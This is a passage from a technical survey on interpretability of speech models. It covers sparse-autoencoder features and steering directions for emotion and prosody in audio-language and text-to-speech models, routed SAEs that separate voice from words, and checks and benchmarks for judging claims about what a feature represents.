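$$\text{attribution}_j = f_j \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j},$$

where $m$ is the log-odds of one answer over the other. A feature scores high if it is active and the answer is sensitive to it. They took the difference between the two classes' average attributions and kept the smallest set of features that made up 95% of the total. These sets contained 33–102 features, at most 0.5% of those available. Clamping them was sufficient to drive the model to the chosen answer in seventeen of eighteen combinations. In the exception, Phi-4-multimodal on angry speech from VESUS, recall rose from 9% to 78%.

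This result also measures recall on only one class, so it has the same weakness as before. The SAE's reconstruction error is also large enough to matter. Qwen2.5-Omni's recall on questions was 13.8% with the original hidden state and 46.5% with the SAE's reconstruction, before any clamping, though the two figures may come from different held-out recordings.

The selected features are not obviously about the voice either. In Qwen2.5-Omni, feature 16,335 is among the top three for all five contrasts. It apparently affects whether the model labels speech as a question or not, as happy or sad, and as angry or neutral. Feature 465 does the same in Phi-4-multimodal. Such a feature might help the model choose between any two options. That would be unsurprising this close to the output, since Peng and Nuchged selected features by their effect on the answer.

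Peng and Nuchged also compared the top features with acoustic measurements that they had not used to select them. For emotion, the correlation with energy reached 0.73 in absolute value. For intonation, the correlation with pitch slope was only about 0.3 in three models, and the features of the fourth, Audio-Flamingo-3, correlated with duration instead. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, the features separated questions and statements into clear clusters despite their weak correlation with pitch slope. Peng and Nuchged infer that these features respond to a more complex cue than the slope, but a question mark in a transcript could produce the same clusters.

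The value of 0.73 belongs to feature 16,335 in Qwen2.5-Omni, which is more active for quiet speech. It comes from angry and neutral recordings pooled together, and a feature that responded only to the emotion could reach it too. If angry recordings are on average $D$ standard deviations louder than neutral ones, a feature that is always 1 for angry speech and 0 for neutral speech has a correlation with loudness of

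$$r = \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + 4}}.$$

With $D = 2$, the correlation is 0.71, even though the feature does not vary with loudness within each emotion. Computing the correlation among the angry recordings alone would show whether the feature tracks energy itself.

### Emotion directions in Moshi

Kuli's October 2026 experiments on Moshi test the edits on a model's voice instead of its choice of words. Kuli fed recordings from the Emotional Speech Dataset into Moshi's own output stream, so that the model processed them as its own speech. The direction for each emotion was the average hidden state for that emotion minus the average for neutral speech, from 800 recordings of each. Kuli then added this direction at layers 0, 8 and 24 while Moshi read 720 neutral sentences aloud, which should have made the voice emotional.

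A linear probe on the hidden states distinguished five emotion categories with up to 60.7% accuracy on new speakers, compared with 20% for guessing. Steering worked much less well. The table shows an emotion classifier's score for the requested emotion, and that score as a share of the score for real recordings, which Kuli calls the ceiling.

| Requested emotion | Score | Share of ceiling | Strongest other emotion | Word error rate |
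|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.177 | 25% | Happy, 0.328 | 32.2% |
| Happy | 0.481 | 76% | Surprised, 0.276 | 61.8% |
| Surprised | 0.136 | 30% | Happy, 0.463 | 71.5% |
| Sad | 0.650 | 145% | Happy, 0.037 | 51.4% |

When Kuli steered the voice toward anger or surprise, the classifier labeled it happy. Sadness was the only target for which no other emotion scored close, and even then the word error rate was about twice the unsteered 24.3%. The sadness score was above the ceiling, but that doesn't mean the speech sounded perfectly sad. Clips steered toward sadness contained nearly twice as much voiced audio as unsteered ones, so the classifier may have been responding largely to slow speech.

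The similarity between the directions explains most of this. At layer 24, angry directions that Kuli built from two separate groups of speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.65, while angry and surprised had 0.60. The two happy directions had a similarity of 0.60, while happy and surprised had 0.59. For these pairs, changing the emotion altered the direction hardly more than changing the speakers did. The sad direction was far from all the others.

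A probe can separate emotions even when their directions nearly coincide. Suppose angry speech moves the hidden state 3 units along a shared direction and 1 unit along its own, and happy speech moves it 3 units along the shared direction and 1 unit along another, with all three directions at right angles. The cosine between the two movements is $9/10$. A probe can ignore the shared part and use the remaining difference, but adding either movement to the hidden state of a neutral voice mostly adds the shared part.

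The obvious remedy is to subtract the shared direction $s$:

$$v(\beta) = v - (1-\beta)(v \cdot s)\,s,$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of the shared part that remains. Removing all of it failed. The angry score fell from 26% of its ceiling to 2% on the 240 sentences used for this test, and surprise fell from 30% to 7%. Removing half helped anger, which rose to 40% and overtook happiness, but made surprise worse. One reason for the failure may be noise. For anger, happiness and surprise, the shared part accounts for about 0.9 of the direction's length, so the remainder has a length of about $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} \approx 0.44$. Kuli rescaled every direction to full length before adding it, which would have magnified any error in the remainder more than twofold.

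Moshi also has trouble producing anger at all. When it re-rendered real angry recordings through its own output codes, the angry score fell to 40% of the original, while the happy score fell only to 85%. Steering toward anger reached 56% of that lower angry score. No listeners judged the results, which all come from one model in an 8-bit version. This version rounds the weights so the model fits on a laptop's graphics card, and Kuli notes that the full-precision model may carry emotion differently.

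### Sparse features and geometry in text-to-speech

Text-to-speech models give researchers more control over the comparison, since they can generate the same sentence in the same voice with and without an emotion. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, used this in June 2026 to find features in IndexTTS2, the model in the circuit-tracing experiment described earlier. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on layer 16. For each emotion they ranked features by

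$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}_j^{\text{emotion}}(u) - \mathbf{1}_j^{\text{neutral}}(u)\right),$$

where the indicator is 1 if feature $j$ is active anywhere in sentence $u$. The top six features for anger all scored 1, meaning that each was active in every angry version and no neutral one. Adding a constant to six features pushed the voice towards an emotion, and subtracting it pushed the voice back towards neutral.

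The table compares this with a single mean-difference direction and with six random features. The first three columns show how similar the generated speech is to real emotional speech. The last two are ratings out of 5 from 20 listeners.

| Edit | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Listeners: emotion | Listeners: naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six selected features | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 3.22 | 3.49 |
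| Mean-difference direction | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 3.10 | 3.38 |
| Six random features | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 1.82 | 3.22 |

The six selected features do barely better than the plain direction. Their advantage is clearer under strong steering, where they caused a word error rate of 0.57%, compared with 2.86% for the plain direction. The results for the random features suggest that automatic scores can be misleading. Their similarity to anger was only 0.02 below that of the selected features, but listeners gave them a much lower rating for emotion overall. The similarity measure uses emotion2vec, which is from the same family as the classifier used for all of Kuli's emotion scores.

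The top six features for anger, happiness and sadness didn't overlap. This may not contradict Kuli's result, because Du and colleagues chose features by comparing each emotion with neutral speech, not with the other emotions, and different features can still have similar effects on the voice. One selected feature raised the average pitch from 168 to 191 Hz, increased the energy by 16% and made the sound brighter, without significantly changing the duration. Those changes would suit joy as well as anger.

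In July 2026, Wang, Bailey and Dang's *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* compared two places to steer emotion in the text-to-speech model CosyVoice2: the language model, which plans the speech as a series of tokens, and the flow-matching module, which turns the tokens into sound. Probes identified emotion in the language model with 80% accuracy for familiar speakers and 71% for new ones. In the flow-matching module, the figures were 89% and 62%, so the signs of emotion there depended more on who was speaking.

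Wang and colleagues also estimated the local dimension of the hidden states, meaning how many independent ways nearby states vary. In the language model, pooling all the emotions gave a dimension 0.84 higher than the average for single emotions. In the flow-matching module, the pooled dimension was 1.48 lower than that average. They conclude that emotions have distinct directions in the language model and share one structure in the flow-matching module. This is compatible with Kuli's finding that the directions nearly coincide, because emotions that share a large component can still differ in smaller ones that add to the dimension.

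In Wang and colleagues' tests, steering the language model gave only modestly better control over mixtures of emotions than steering the flow-matching module. The correlation between the intended and measured rankings of emotions was at best 0.21 for the language model and 0.19 for the flow-matching module on CREMA-D, and 0.22 and 0.14 on IEMOCAP. Steering the language model also preserved the speaker's identity better. Steering both at once made the emotion stronger, but on CREMA-D it controlled the mixture less well than steering the language model alone.

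### Emotion or arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their arousal, which is how activated a person is, and their valence, which is how pleasant the feeling is. Anger, joy and surprise are high in arousal, and sadness is low. High arousal tends to make a voice louder and higher-pitched whatever the valence, which is why angry and happy speech are acoustically similar. An edit that raises arousal could therefore be mistaken for one that adds anger if the test compares angry speech only with neutral speech.

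Kuli's results fit this explanation. If the shared direction is mainly arousal, adding the angry direction makes the voice more excited without making it clearly unpleasant, and a classifier might well call that happy. This would also explain the failure after removing the shared part, because a voice without arousal no longer sounds angry. Arousal is part of what an anger feature should detect, but the feature must also stay low for happy speech. The hidden states do contain information that separates the two emotions, since a probe told angry from happy with up to 76.7% accuracy. The best accuracy was higher for the other nine pairs of emotions, but 76.7% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

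The emotion results of Peng and Nuchged don't show whether a direction represents a specific emotion or only arousal. Their contrasts are happy against sad and angry against neutral, and the first emotion in each pair has higher arousal. A single arousal direction could produce positive slopes in all fourteen emotion tests, and it would explain the correlations with energy.

Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that neurons can represent something more specific than arousal. If their anger neurons represented only arousal, deactivating them should also have hurt the recognition of joy and surprise, but the average effect on other emotions was slightly positive. However, their recordings don't use the same words for each emotion. A model could judge from the voice that a speaker is excited and from the words that the excitement is unpleasant, and deactivating neurons that combine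 the two would produce the same result.

The missing experiment would contrast angry and happy recordings of the same sentences at equal loudness. CREMA-D contains suitable pairs, and the edits of Peng and Nuchged would need little change. If adding the resulting direction made the model label angry speech as angry more often, without making it label happy speech as angry, arousal could no longer explain the effect.

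## Training features to separate voice from words

The sparse autoencoders described so far learned their features without labels. Researchers used labels such as "angry" and "neutral" only afterwards, to choose among the features. In October 2026, Guta and colleagues at the University of Cambridge used labels during training. Their routed sparse autoencoder sorts its features into one group for the words and another for the voice.

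A theoretical argument for training features to separate voice from words comes from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018), which proves that unsupervised learning can't separate the factors behind a dataset without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. Sparsity is one such assumption, but it doesn't distinguish voice from words, so an SAE can still learn combined features such as "angry ah".

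### How routing works

The method starts from a frozen speech encoder, either WavLM Large or SPEAR XLarge, both of which learned from speech without transcripts. It has six parts:

1. The encoder processes a recording. The software rescales the vectors from each layer and averages them across layers, leaving one vector per frame.
2. A TopK SAE rewrites this vector using 5,120 features, of which 256 can be active.
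3. A mask assigns every feature to either the linguistic or the paralinguistic route, with the same assignment for all recordings.
4. Small networks called task heads learn to read the speech sounds from the linguistic route, and the speaker, emotion, pitch and energy from the paralinguistic route.
5. Other small networks, the adversaries, try to read the same properties from the opposite routes, and the SAE learns to make them fail.
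6. The decoder reconstructs the encoder's vector from both routes together.

If $z$ is the sparse code and $m_L$ and $m_P$ are masks of zeros and ones, the routes are

$$z_L = m_L \odot z, \qquad z_P = m_P \odot z, \qquad m_L + m_P = 1.$$

They share no features and add up to the complete code.

The adversaries work through gradient reversal. If raising a linguistic feature slightly would help an adversary recognise the speaker, ordinary training would raise it. A gradient reversal layer multiplies the gradient by $-\gamma$ on its way back to the SAE, so the SAE lowers the feature instead, while the adversary keeps improving.

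Each route also needs a quota of active features, because the large differences between speech sounds could otherwise take up the places needed for weaker vocal cues. In the fixed version, the linguistic route has 4,096 features with 240 active, and the paralinguistic route has 1,024 with 16 active. In the learned version, all features first share a single quota of 256 while the SAE learns the route assignments. After 4,000 training steps, Guta and colleagues freeze the assignments and set each route's quota to the average number of active features it has used.

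### Separation on read speech

Guta and colleagues tested each route for speech sounds and speaker identity on LibriSpeech's audiobook recordings. The table shows the percentage of speech sounds that a recogniser got wrong and the percentage of recordings for which a probe identified the speaker. Guessing among the 251 speakers would be correct 0.4% of the time.

| Encoder and quotas | Sound errors: linguistic | Sound errors: paralinguistic | Speaker: linguistic | Speaker: paralinguistic |
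|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR, fixed | 10.0 | 99.6 | 6.2 | 99.8 |
| SPEAR, learned | 8.9 | 80.3 | 0.6 | 99.8 |
| SPEAR, learned, no adversaries | 4.8 | 12.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| WavLM, fixed | 10.7 | 94.8 | 0.8 | 99.6 |
| WavLM, learned | 9.4 | 80.8 | 14.8 | 99.8 |

With learned quotas on SPEAR, the linguistic route reveals almost nothing about who is speaking. The third row shows that this is because of the adversaries. Without them, the task heads put each kind of information into the intended route but didn't keep it out of the other. *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* (2026) similarly found that training a representation for linguistic content doesn't by itself exclude other acoustic information.

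Removing information about the speaker also removes some information about the words. When Guta and colleagues left out only the speaker adversary, the linguistic route's error rate on speech sounds was 5.0%, compared with 8.9% for the full method. Speakers pronounce the same vowel differently, so some of the information about the sound is also information about the speaker.

These results come from new probes because an adversary's failure is only weak evidence that the encoder has removed the information. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a text encoder until its adversary could predict a writer's race with only 49% accuracy, no better than guessing. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the finished vectors, reached 56%. *SISER* (2026) describes another weakness of gradient reversal, which rewards the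 encoder for any kind of error the adversary makes. An adversary that always confuses speaker A with speaker B has an accuracy of zero, but a new classifier could learn to swap the names. *SISER* instead trains the encoder to make all speakers look equally likely.

Guta and colleagues conclude that fixed quotas are better at keeping the voice out of the linguistic route. That is true for WavLM, but the speaker results for SPEAR on LibriSpeech show the opposite. Guta and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the difference between the encoders, 0.6% versus 14.8%, may not be stable.

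### Swapping one route

Guta and colleagues also interpolated routes from different speakers' recordings to the same length and combined them. They decoded each combination into SPEAR vectors, then applied classifiers trained on ordinary reconstructions to those vectors.

Replacing the paralinguistic route with that of a new recording preserved about 99% of the original speech sounds, and the classifier named the new speaker in 97–98% of cases. Replacing the linguistic route instead made about 99% of the sounds match the new recording, while the classifier still named the original speaker in 96–97% of cases.

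A swap can succeed even if the separation is incomplete. Suppose the linguistic route contains weak evidence for speaker A and the swapped-in paralinguistic route contains strong evidence for speaker B. The classifier will predict B, although a probe on the linguistic route alone could still identify A. The swaps therefore show which route has more influence on the classifier's prediction.

The tests also cover only words and speaker identity. An equivalent test for tone would swap the paralinguistic routes of an angry and a happy recording by the same person. The evaluation examines only SPEAR's vectors and produces no audio to listen to.

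### Podcast speech

The separation is weaker on natural speech from MSP-Podcast, where Guta and colleagues trained new SAEs and tested all the properties. Each table cell shows the linguistic route first and the paralinguistic route second. Emotion recall is the average over the emotion categories, and the last two columns show correlations with measured pitch and energy.

| Encoder and quotas | Speaker accuracy (%) | Emotion recall (%) | Pitch | Energy |
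|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR, fixed | 20.7; 76.5 | 51.7; 67.4 | 0.12; 0.56 | 0.78; 0.92 |
| SPEAR, learned | 32.3; 73.8 | 60.3; 67.9 | 0.24; 0.58 | 0.83; 0.92 |
| WavLM, fixed | 18.6; 69.4 | 48.0; 60.1 | 0.08; 0.52 | 0.80; 0.96 |
| WavLM, learned | 29.2; 70.6 | 53.6; 60.7 | 0.21; 0.52 | 0.90; 0.96 |

Pitch mostly disappears from the linguistic route, but emotion and energy don't. The linguistic route may contain more about the voice than these figures suggest, because the probes evidently don't extract everything available. With fixed quotas on SPEAR, a probe on the complete code identified the speaker in 66.0% of cases, compared with 76.5% for a probe on the paralinguistic route alone, even though the complete code includes that route.

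The split partly transfers between corpora. Guta and colleagues applied the SPEAR models trained on LibriSpeech to MSP-Podcast, retraining only the probes. With learned quotas, the probes identified the speaker with 3.0% accuracy from the linguistic route and 82.3% from the other route. The linguistic route revealed much less about the speaker than when the SAE was trained on podcasts, but probes on it also made more errors in recognizing speech sounds (44.6% against 35.0%). They don't report emotion or pitch for this test, so it doesn't show that a split between words and tone would transfer.

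### Leakage or a real link

The linguistic route may legitimately carry some emotion, because people choose different words when they are angry. *ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) compared text and speech models on eight emotions in MSP-Podcast. A language model given only transcripts reached an average F1 of 33.7%, close to the 34.4% of a WavLM model given only audio. The text model was better at recognising fear and disgust, and the speech model was better at anger. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (Combei, 2025) obtained slightly better results from words (51.5%) than from sound (49.3%) on dialogue from *Friends*.

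Energy also depends on the words, since vowels are usually louder than consonants and both are louder than a pause. A route that identifies speech sounds can therefore predict much of the energy in each frame without containing anything about the speaker's mood. Pitch depends much less on the speech sound, which may be why the adversary could remove more of the pitch information.

But the words can't explain all of the remaining emotion. On SPEAR, the fixed version got fewer speech sounds wrong than the learned version (30.6% against 35.0%), yet its linguistic route revealed less emotion (51.7% against 60.3%). The pattern was the same on WavLM. So at least part of the emotion in the learned version's linguistic route wasn't needed to recognise the sounds, and is probably leakage.

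Training on natural speech also makes the objectives conflict. If someone says "I'm furious", the task head rewards the linguistic route for keeping the sounds of "furious", while the emotion adversary penalises it for revealing anger. *SelfTTS* (2026) describes a similar problem with correlated labels. If only one speaker in a dataset is expressive, standard gradient reversal can't use speaker labels to remove that speaker's identity from an emotion representation.

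Matched recordings would provide a much cleaner test. In *From Speech to Editable Concepts*, Zhang and Hain (2026) fine-tuned language models to recognise emotion from transcripts alone. The models reached an average F1 of about 70% on IEMOCAP but only 11–12% on the matched sentences of CREMA-D. If a probe on the linguistic route scored well above 12% on CREMA-D, the extra information would have to come from the delivery. Guta and colleagues don't report this test.

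### What the separation costs and leaves out

The routed SAEs reconstruct the encoder's vectors less accurately than an SAE trained only to reconstruct them. For SPEAR on LibriSpeech, the mean squared error was 0.066 for the reconstruction-only SAE, 0.163 with learned quotas and 0.179 with fixed quotas. For WavLM, the corresponding errors were 0.043, 0.108 and 0.113. On MSP-Podcast, the error roughly doubled for both encoders. As with SAE clamping, this error would enter the model along with any edit.

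The method also doesn't show what individual features represent. Even with a perfect split, the paralinguistic route would mix features for the speaker, emotion, pitch and energy, and Guta and colleagues don't test whether any single feature represents anger. Properties without labels have no task head or adversary of their own, so a feature for breathiness might end up in the paralinguistic route because it helps identify speakers, but one for sarcasm could end up in either route.

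SPEAR and WavLM are speech encoders with no language model attached, so the experiments can't show whether an audio-language model represents words and voice separately, or whether it uses either one to answer.

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assigns known meanings to some of a text model's SAE features during training, so those features don't need to be named afterwards. The researchers first trained an SAE on GPT-2 without labels. They then reserved one feature for each of six relations, such as a person's birth date or university, and left 10,000 features free. Extra training made each reserved feature respond to its own relation and discouraged the free features from duplicating it. Switching from one reserved feature to another changed the model's answer as intended in 94.8% of cases. The same design could reserve features for anger, whispering and rising pitch.

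### Earlier methods and other uses of labels

Researchers were separating speakers' voices from their words long before they applied SAEs to speech. Li, Zhu and Li review several approaches in *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Models via Interpretability* (2025). AutoVC limited how much information its content encoder could pass on, so that less of the speaker's voice would get through. ContentVec was trained on recordings with altered voices, which reduced speaker identification accuracy from 73.7% to 37.7%. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) describes FACodec, a codec that uses supervision to divide speech into timbre, content, prosody and acoustic detail.

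*Eta-WavLM* (Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear speaker component and subtracts it from WavLM's vectors. When Guta and colleagues tested this method on LibriSpeech, speaker accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 95.4%, far less than with the routed SAEs, but the method also damaged the speech sounds less, with an error rate of 7.3%.

Synthetic speech can remove the natural link between two properties, such as words and speaker. In *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models*, Cox and Barker (2026) used a synthesiser to read 256 texts in each of 32 voices. The training required only information about whether two recordings shared a text or a voice. It produced separate content and speaker representations, but the speaker representation from WavLM still predicted spoken keywords with 84.9% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for the content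 representation. Adding emotion as a third controlled property would bring this method closer to tone of voice.

Other methods test for labelled concepts in a model that is already trained. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) trains a linear classifier to find a direction for a concept such as gender, then measures how sensitive the model's score is to movement along that direction. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) tests acoustic concepts in a system that decides whether two recordings are of the same speaker. Probes recognised breathiness and roughness with about 88% accuracy on new speakers. The language model's decision was significantly sensitive to both directions, but that of a separate verification head was not.

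Concept bottleneck models base their predictions only on named properties. In *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment*, Chen and Hirschberg (2026) fine-tuned Audio-Flamingo-Next on clinicians' ratings of voice quality. The model's scores were then the only input to a simple classifier for depression or a speech disorder. Before fine-tuning, the model's ratings of roughness had essentially no correlation with the clinicians'. Afterwards, the average correlation across all the rated qualities was 0.52. This method names the model's outputs rather than its internal features, but a model trained this way might be better at naming those features.

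### Known and unknown features

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about text models, argues that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts a researcher can't specify in advance. For known concepts, simpler methods often work better. In one evaluation the paper reviews, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better across 113 tasks than classifiers trained on the original hidden states. One reason is that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the state it reconstructs.

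A supervised method is a sensible place to start for anger, because a researcher has a label and matched recordings. It's less suitable for finding which vocal cues make a model treat a speaker as untrustworthy, because nobody knows which labels to supply.

Zhang and Hain show how much a list of named concepts can miss. They described each recording in words, using its transcript, five measures of pitch, loudness and speaking rate, and the speaker's estimated age and gender. On CREMA-D, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni reached an average F1 of 45.6% from these descriptions and 78.7% from the audio. Part of the gap arises because the descriptions reduced each measurement to five levels, and because training on audio also adapted the encoder and projector. But the list omitted voice quality and the shape of the melody, and an unsupervised SAE might find features for either.

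Supervised features have a different weakness, which is that training can create a neat division the original model doesn't use. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the match between features and concepts in AlignSAE comes from the training objective and may not reflect GPT-2's own organisation. Similarly, the routed SAE shows that SPEAR's vectors can be approximated as a sum of two largely separate parts, but not that SPEAR computes those parts separately.

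Guta and colleagues didn't settle which approach separates voice from words better, because they probed only the complete code of the SAE trained without labels, which naturally contained both. A fairer comparison would use labels after training to divide that SAE's features into two groups, much as Peng and Nuchged used labels to select features in audio-language models, and then probe each group. The result might still favour the routed SAE, because Aparin and colleagues had to remove about a third of an unsupervised SAE's features to erase an accent.

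## Judging a claim that a feature represents a vocal property

Whether researchers find a feature with labels or without them, its name is a claim that others can test. Suppose a paper reports an anger feature in an audio-language model. A reviewer could apply eight checks, starting with those that need only recordings and hidden states:

1. Compare angry and neutral recordings of the same sentences. The claim fails if the feature responds equally to both.
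2. Repeat the comparison with speakers whose recordings played no part in finding the feature. The claim fails if the difference disappears.
3. Repeat it with natural speech. The claim fails if the feature responds only to actors.
4. Use the name, or an acoustic measurement that it implies, to predict which new recordings activate the feature. The claim fails if the predictions are no better than chance, or no better than with a broader name such as "a person speaking".
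5. Change the feature, then ask the model about anger and about other properties, including happiness. The claim fails if the other answers change as much as the answer about anger.
6. Make the same change while the model transcribes the recordings. The claim fails if the model makes many more word errors.
7. Train the SAE again from a different random seed. The claim fails if no similar feature appears.
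8. Compare the feature with a linear probe and a mean-difference direction built from the same recordings. The feature fails if the simpler method works equally well.

A feature that fails only the last check may still represent anger, but the SAE has added little beyond what a simpler method could show. The third check also needs a transcript-only baseline, because the words are no longer fixed.

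The usual SAE diagnostics can't replace any of these checks. Du and colleagues report that the SAE they trained on a text-to-speech model had a normalised reconstruction error of 0.129 and no permanently inactive features. An SAE with a bad value for either is worth retraining, but neither number measures whether a feature responds to anger or to loudness.

### How a check can mislead

A feature can pass the first check by tracking who is speaking, for instance if the loudest actor also sounds most convincingly angry. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) offers a useful control for properties that change over time. It adds hand-built measurements of prosody to a detector of turn timing, then shifts the measurements in time. The shift destroys information about timing but preserves a speaker's usual pitch, so any remaining benefit comes from identifying the speaker.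 With the speech encoder's raw input, the measurements added 0.053 bits per frame, almost all of it from timing information. After one stack of encoder layers, they added only 0.021 bits.

A reviewer could apply the same time shift to a supposed feature for rising pitch. If its activation predicts the pitch several seconds later as well as it predicts the current pitch, the feature reflects who is speaking and not the melody of their speech.

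Fourth, a correlation with an acoustic measurement should hold in a second corpus. Peng and Nuchged found that the same three features in Qwen2.5-Omni were the most important for telling angry from neutral speech in both CREMA-D and VESUS. The absolute values of the features' correlations with variation in energy were 0.67–0.73 in CREMA-D but only 0.35–0.39 in VESUS. For one feature in Audio-Flamingo-3, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.10. A feature that measured loudness should track it about equally well in both corpora. The drop is consistent with a feature that responds to emotion, because the link between emotion and loudness can be weaker in one corpus than in another.

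The transcription check matters most for strong edits. In Whisper, the moderate SAE edit by Aparin and colleagues did little harm to transcription. Tripling its strength cut false detections of speech to 0–3% but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

Side effects also matter when comparing a feature with a simpler method. In the same experiment, a plain steering direction reduced false detections to 15–32%, depending on the dataset, with a word error rate of 5.3%. The moderate SAE edit reduced them to 9–14%, with a word error rate of 5.5%. Steering slightly more strongly along the plain direction might have narrowed this difference, so a fair comparison would adjust both edits until they had the same word error rate.

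### Three published claims

The table applies the checks to AR&D's emotion features, the emotion-sensitive neurons of Zhao and colleagues, and the prosody features that Peng and Nuchged found at the answer position.

| Check | AR&D's emotion features | Emotion-sensitive neurons | Prosody features at the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same words | Not tested | Not tested | Passed |
| 2. New speakers | Not tested | Passed, unevenly | Passed, as reported |
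| 3. Natural speech | Not tested | Passed, with a weaker effect | Not tested |
| 4. Name or measurement predicts activation | Not tested | Not tested | Mixed for emotion, failed for intonation |
| 5. Edit is specific | Not tested | Passed for other emotions | Not tested directly |
| 6. Transcription survives | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| 7. Reappears with a new seed | Not tested | Does not apply | Not tested |
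| 8. Beats a simpler method | Not tested | Not tested | Failed, about equal |

Editing changed the models' answers in all three studies, so each group found something that can influence the output. Whether it represents the vocal property it is named after is still an open question. The third column has the most failures mainly because Peng and Nuchged ran the most tests.

Faisal and colleagues report none of the eight checks for AR&D's emotion features. They compared steering only with the model's original activations, a much weaker baseline than a mean-difference direction.

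The neurons pass the second and third checks because Zhao and colleagues selected them in one corpus and deactivated them in others, including the natural speech of MSP-Podcast. They pass the fifth because deactivating them mostly left the other emotions unaffected, although nobody has tested the effect on properties such as gender or age. The seed check doesn't apply because the neurons are part of the model, not of a separately trained SAE.

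Another check is to select neurons again using a different sample of recordings and see whether they are the same. Zhao and colleagues found that neurons selected using a small number of correctly answered recordings per emotion had about the same effect as neurons selected using hundreds. This shows that the effect is stable, but it doesn't show that the neurons were the same, because different sets of neurons could have the same effect.

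For the prosody features, the second verdict depends on how Peng and Nuchged divided the recordings. They write that no test clip shares an actor or a sentence with the training data, but they also describe holding out combinations of speaker and sentence. That alone would allow the same actor to appear in both the training and test data with different sentences. Publishing the list of speakers in each set would show whether any actor appears in both.

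They didn't directly test whether an edit for anger also changes answers about intonation, but the selected features give some reason to expect it would. Besides the shared features in Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-multimodal, one feature in Audio-Flamingo-3 is among the top three for four of the five contrasts, including question versus statement.

On the last check, Peng and Nuchged count 17 successes out of 18 for the sparse features and 15 for the mean-difference direction. These counts overstate the gap, because for happy speech from VESUS in Phi-4-multimodal, only the features count as a success, although recall reached 99.3% with the features and 99.2% with the direction. The only other difference is intonation in DeSTA2.5-Audio, where the features raised recall to 100% and the direction left it at zero.

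At a strength of 1, the direction gave higher recall in ten of the eighteen cases and the features in six. The two strengths aren't strictly comparable, because passing the hidden state through the SAE already changes some answers. Peng and Nuchged present the sparse edits as a replication of their earlier result, so a tie doesn't undermine their argument, but it means the edits aren't yet evidence that SAE features control tone better than a plain direction.

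### Benchmarks for text models

One reason for the empty cells is that each audio study has to devise its own tests. Researchers who work on text can use a shared set. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight measures of SAE quality and applies them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The measures cover whether single features match known concepts, whether a language model can describe the features, how well the SAE preserves the original model's behaviour, and whether different concepts have separate features.

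Two of the measures would be especially useful for speech. One is for feature absorption, which occurs when a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specific feature covers. In text, a feature for words that start with "s" might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason. Similarly, an anger feature could miss shouted anger if the SAE also had a feature for shouting. A reviewer who tested the anger feature only on shouting would then wrongly conclude that it doesn't represent anger.

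Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one text version, the classifier learns to recognise professions from examples in which profession and gender always go together. The test then removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures whether the classifier recognises professions better. An audio version could train an emotion classifier on angry men and neutral women from CREMA-D, remove the gender features, and test the classifier on neutral men and angry women.

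Copying SAEBench unchanged would be a mistake. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of its evaluations and recommends abandoning two, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. At the largest setting, which removes 500 features, the spurious correlation removal score fell as an SAE trained, when it should rise. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the features for one class harms that class's classifier more than the others. When Chanin scored the same SAE five times at a setting of 50 features, the standard deviation was 23% of the average score.

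The most reliable measure used probes trained on a few SAE features across 113 datasets, up from five datasets in the original version. Its scores varied by only 0.2%, but they still did not reliably separate SAEs of similar design. On several other measures, when four variants were retrained from three seeds, a different variant scored best with each seed. An audio benchmark would therefore need many labelled properties and several training runs per SAE, which would take much more work than the single runs in most audio papers.

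### Testing whether an edit is specific

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for the fifth check. It covers five kinds of thing, such as cities and occupations, each with at least four attributes. To test a candidate feature for a city's continent, a researcher copies its value from a sentence about Tokyo into the model's processing of a sentence about Paris. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still answer that people in Paris speak French.

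The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended answer changes correctly. The Isolation score is the share in which answers about the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}).$$

An edit that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Isolation of 1, so it scores 0.5. An edit that changes every attribute to Tokyo's value also scores 0.5. A score of 0.6 is therefore only slightly better than either of these edits, and the two parts are more informative than their average. Huang and colleagues also test each feature on new cities and new wordings of the questions. The equivalent for a vocal feature is to test it on new speakers and new sentences.

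In an audio version, recordings would replace the cities, and pitch, energy, speaking rate and voice quality would replace the attributes. If recording A is high-pitched and loud and recording B is low-pitched and quiet, copying the pitch feature from B into A should change the answer about pitch from "high" to "low" but leave the answer about loudness as "loud".

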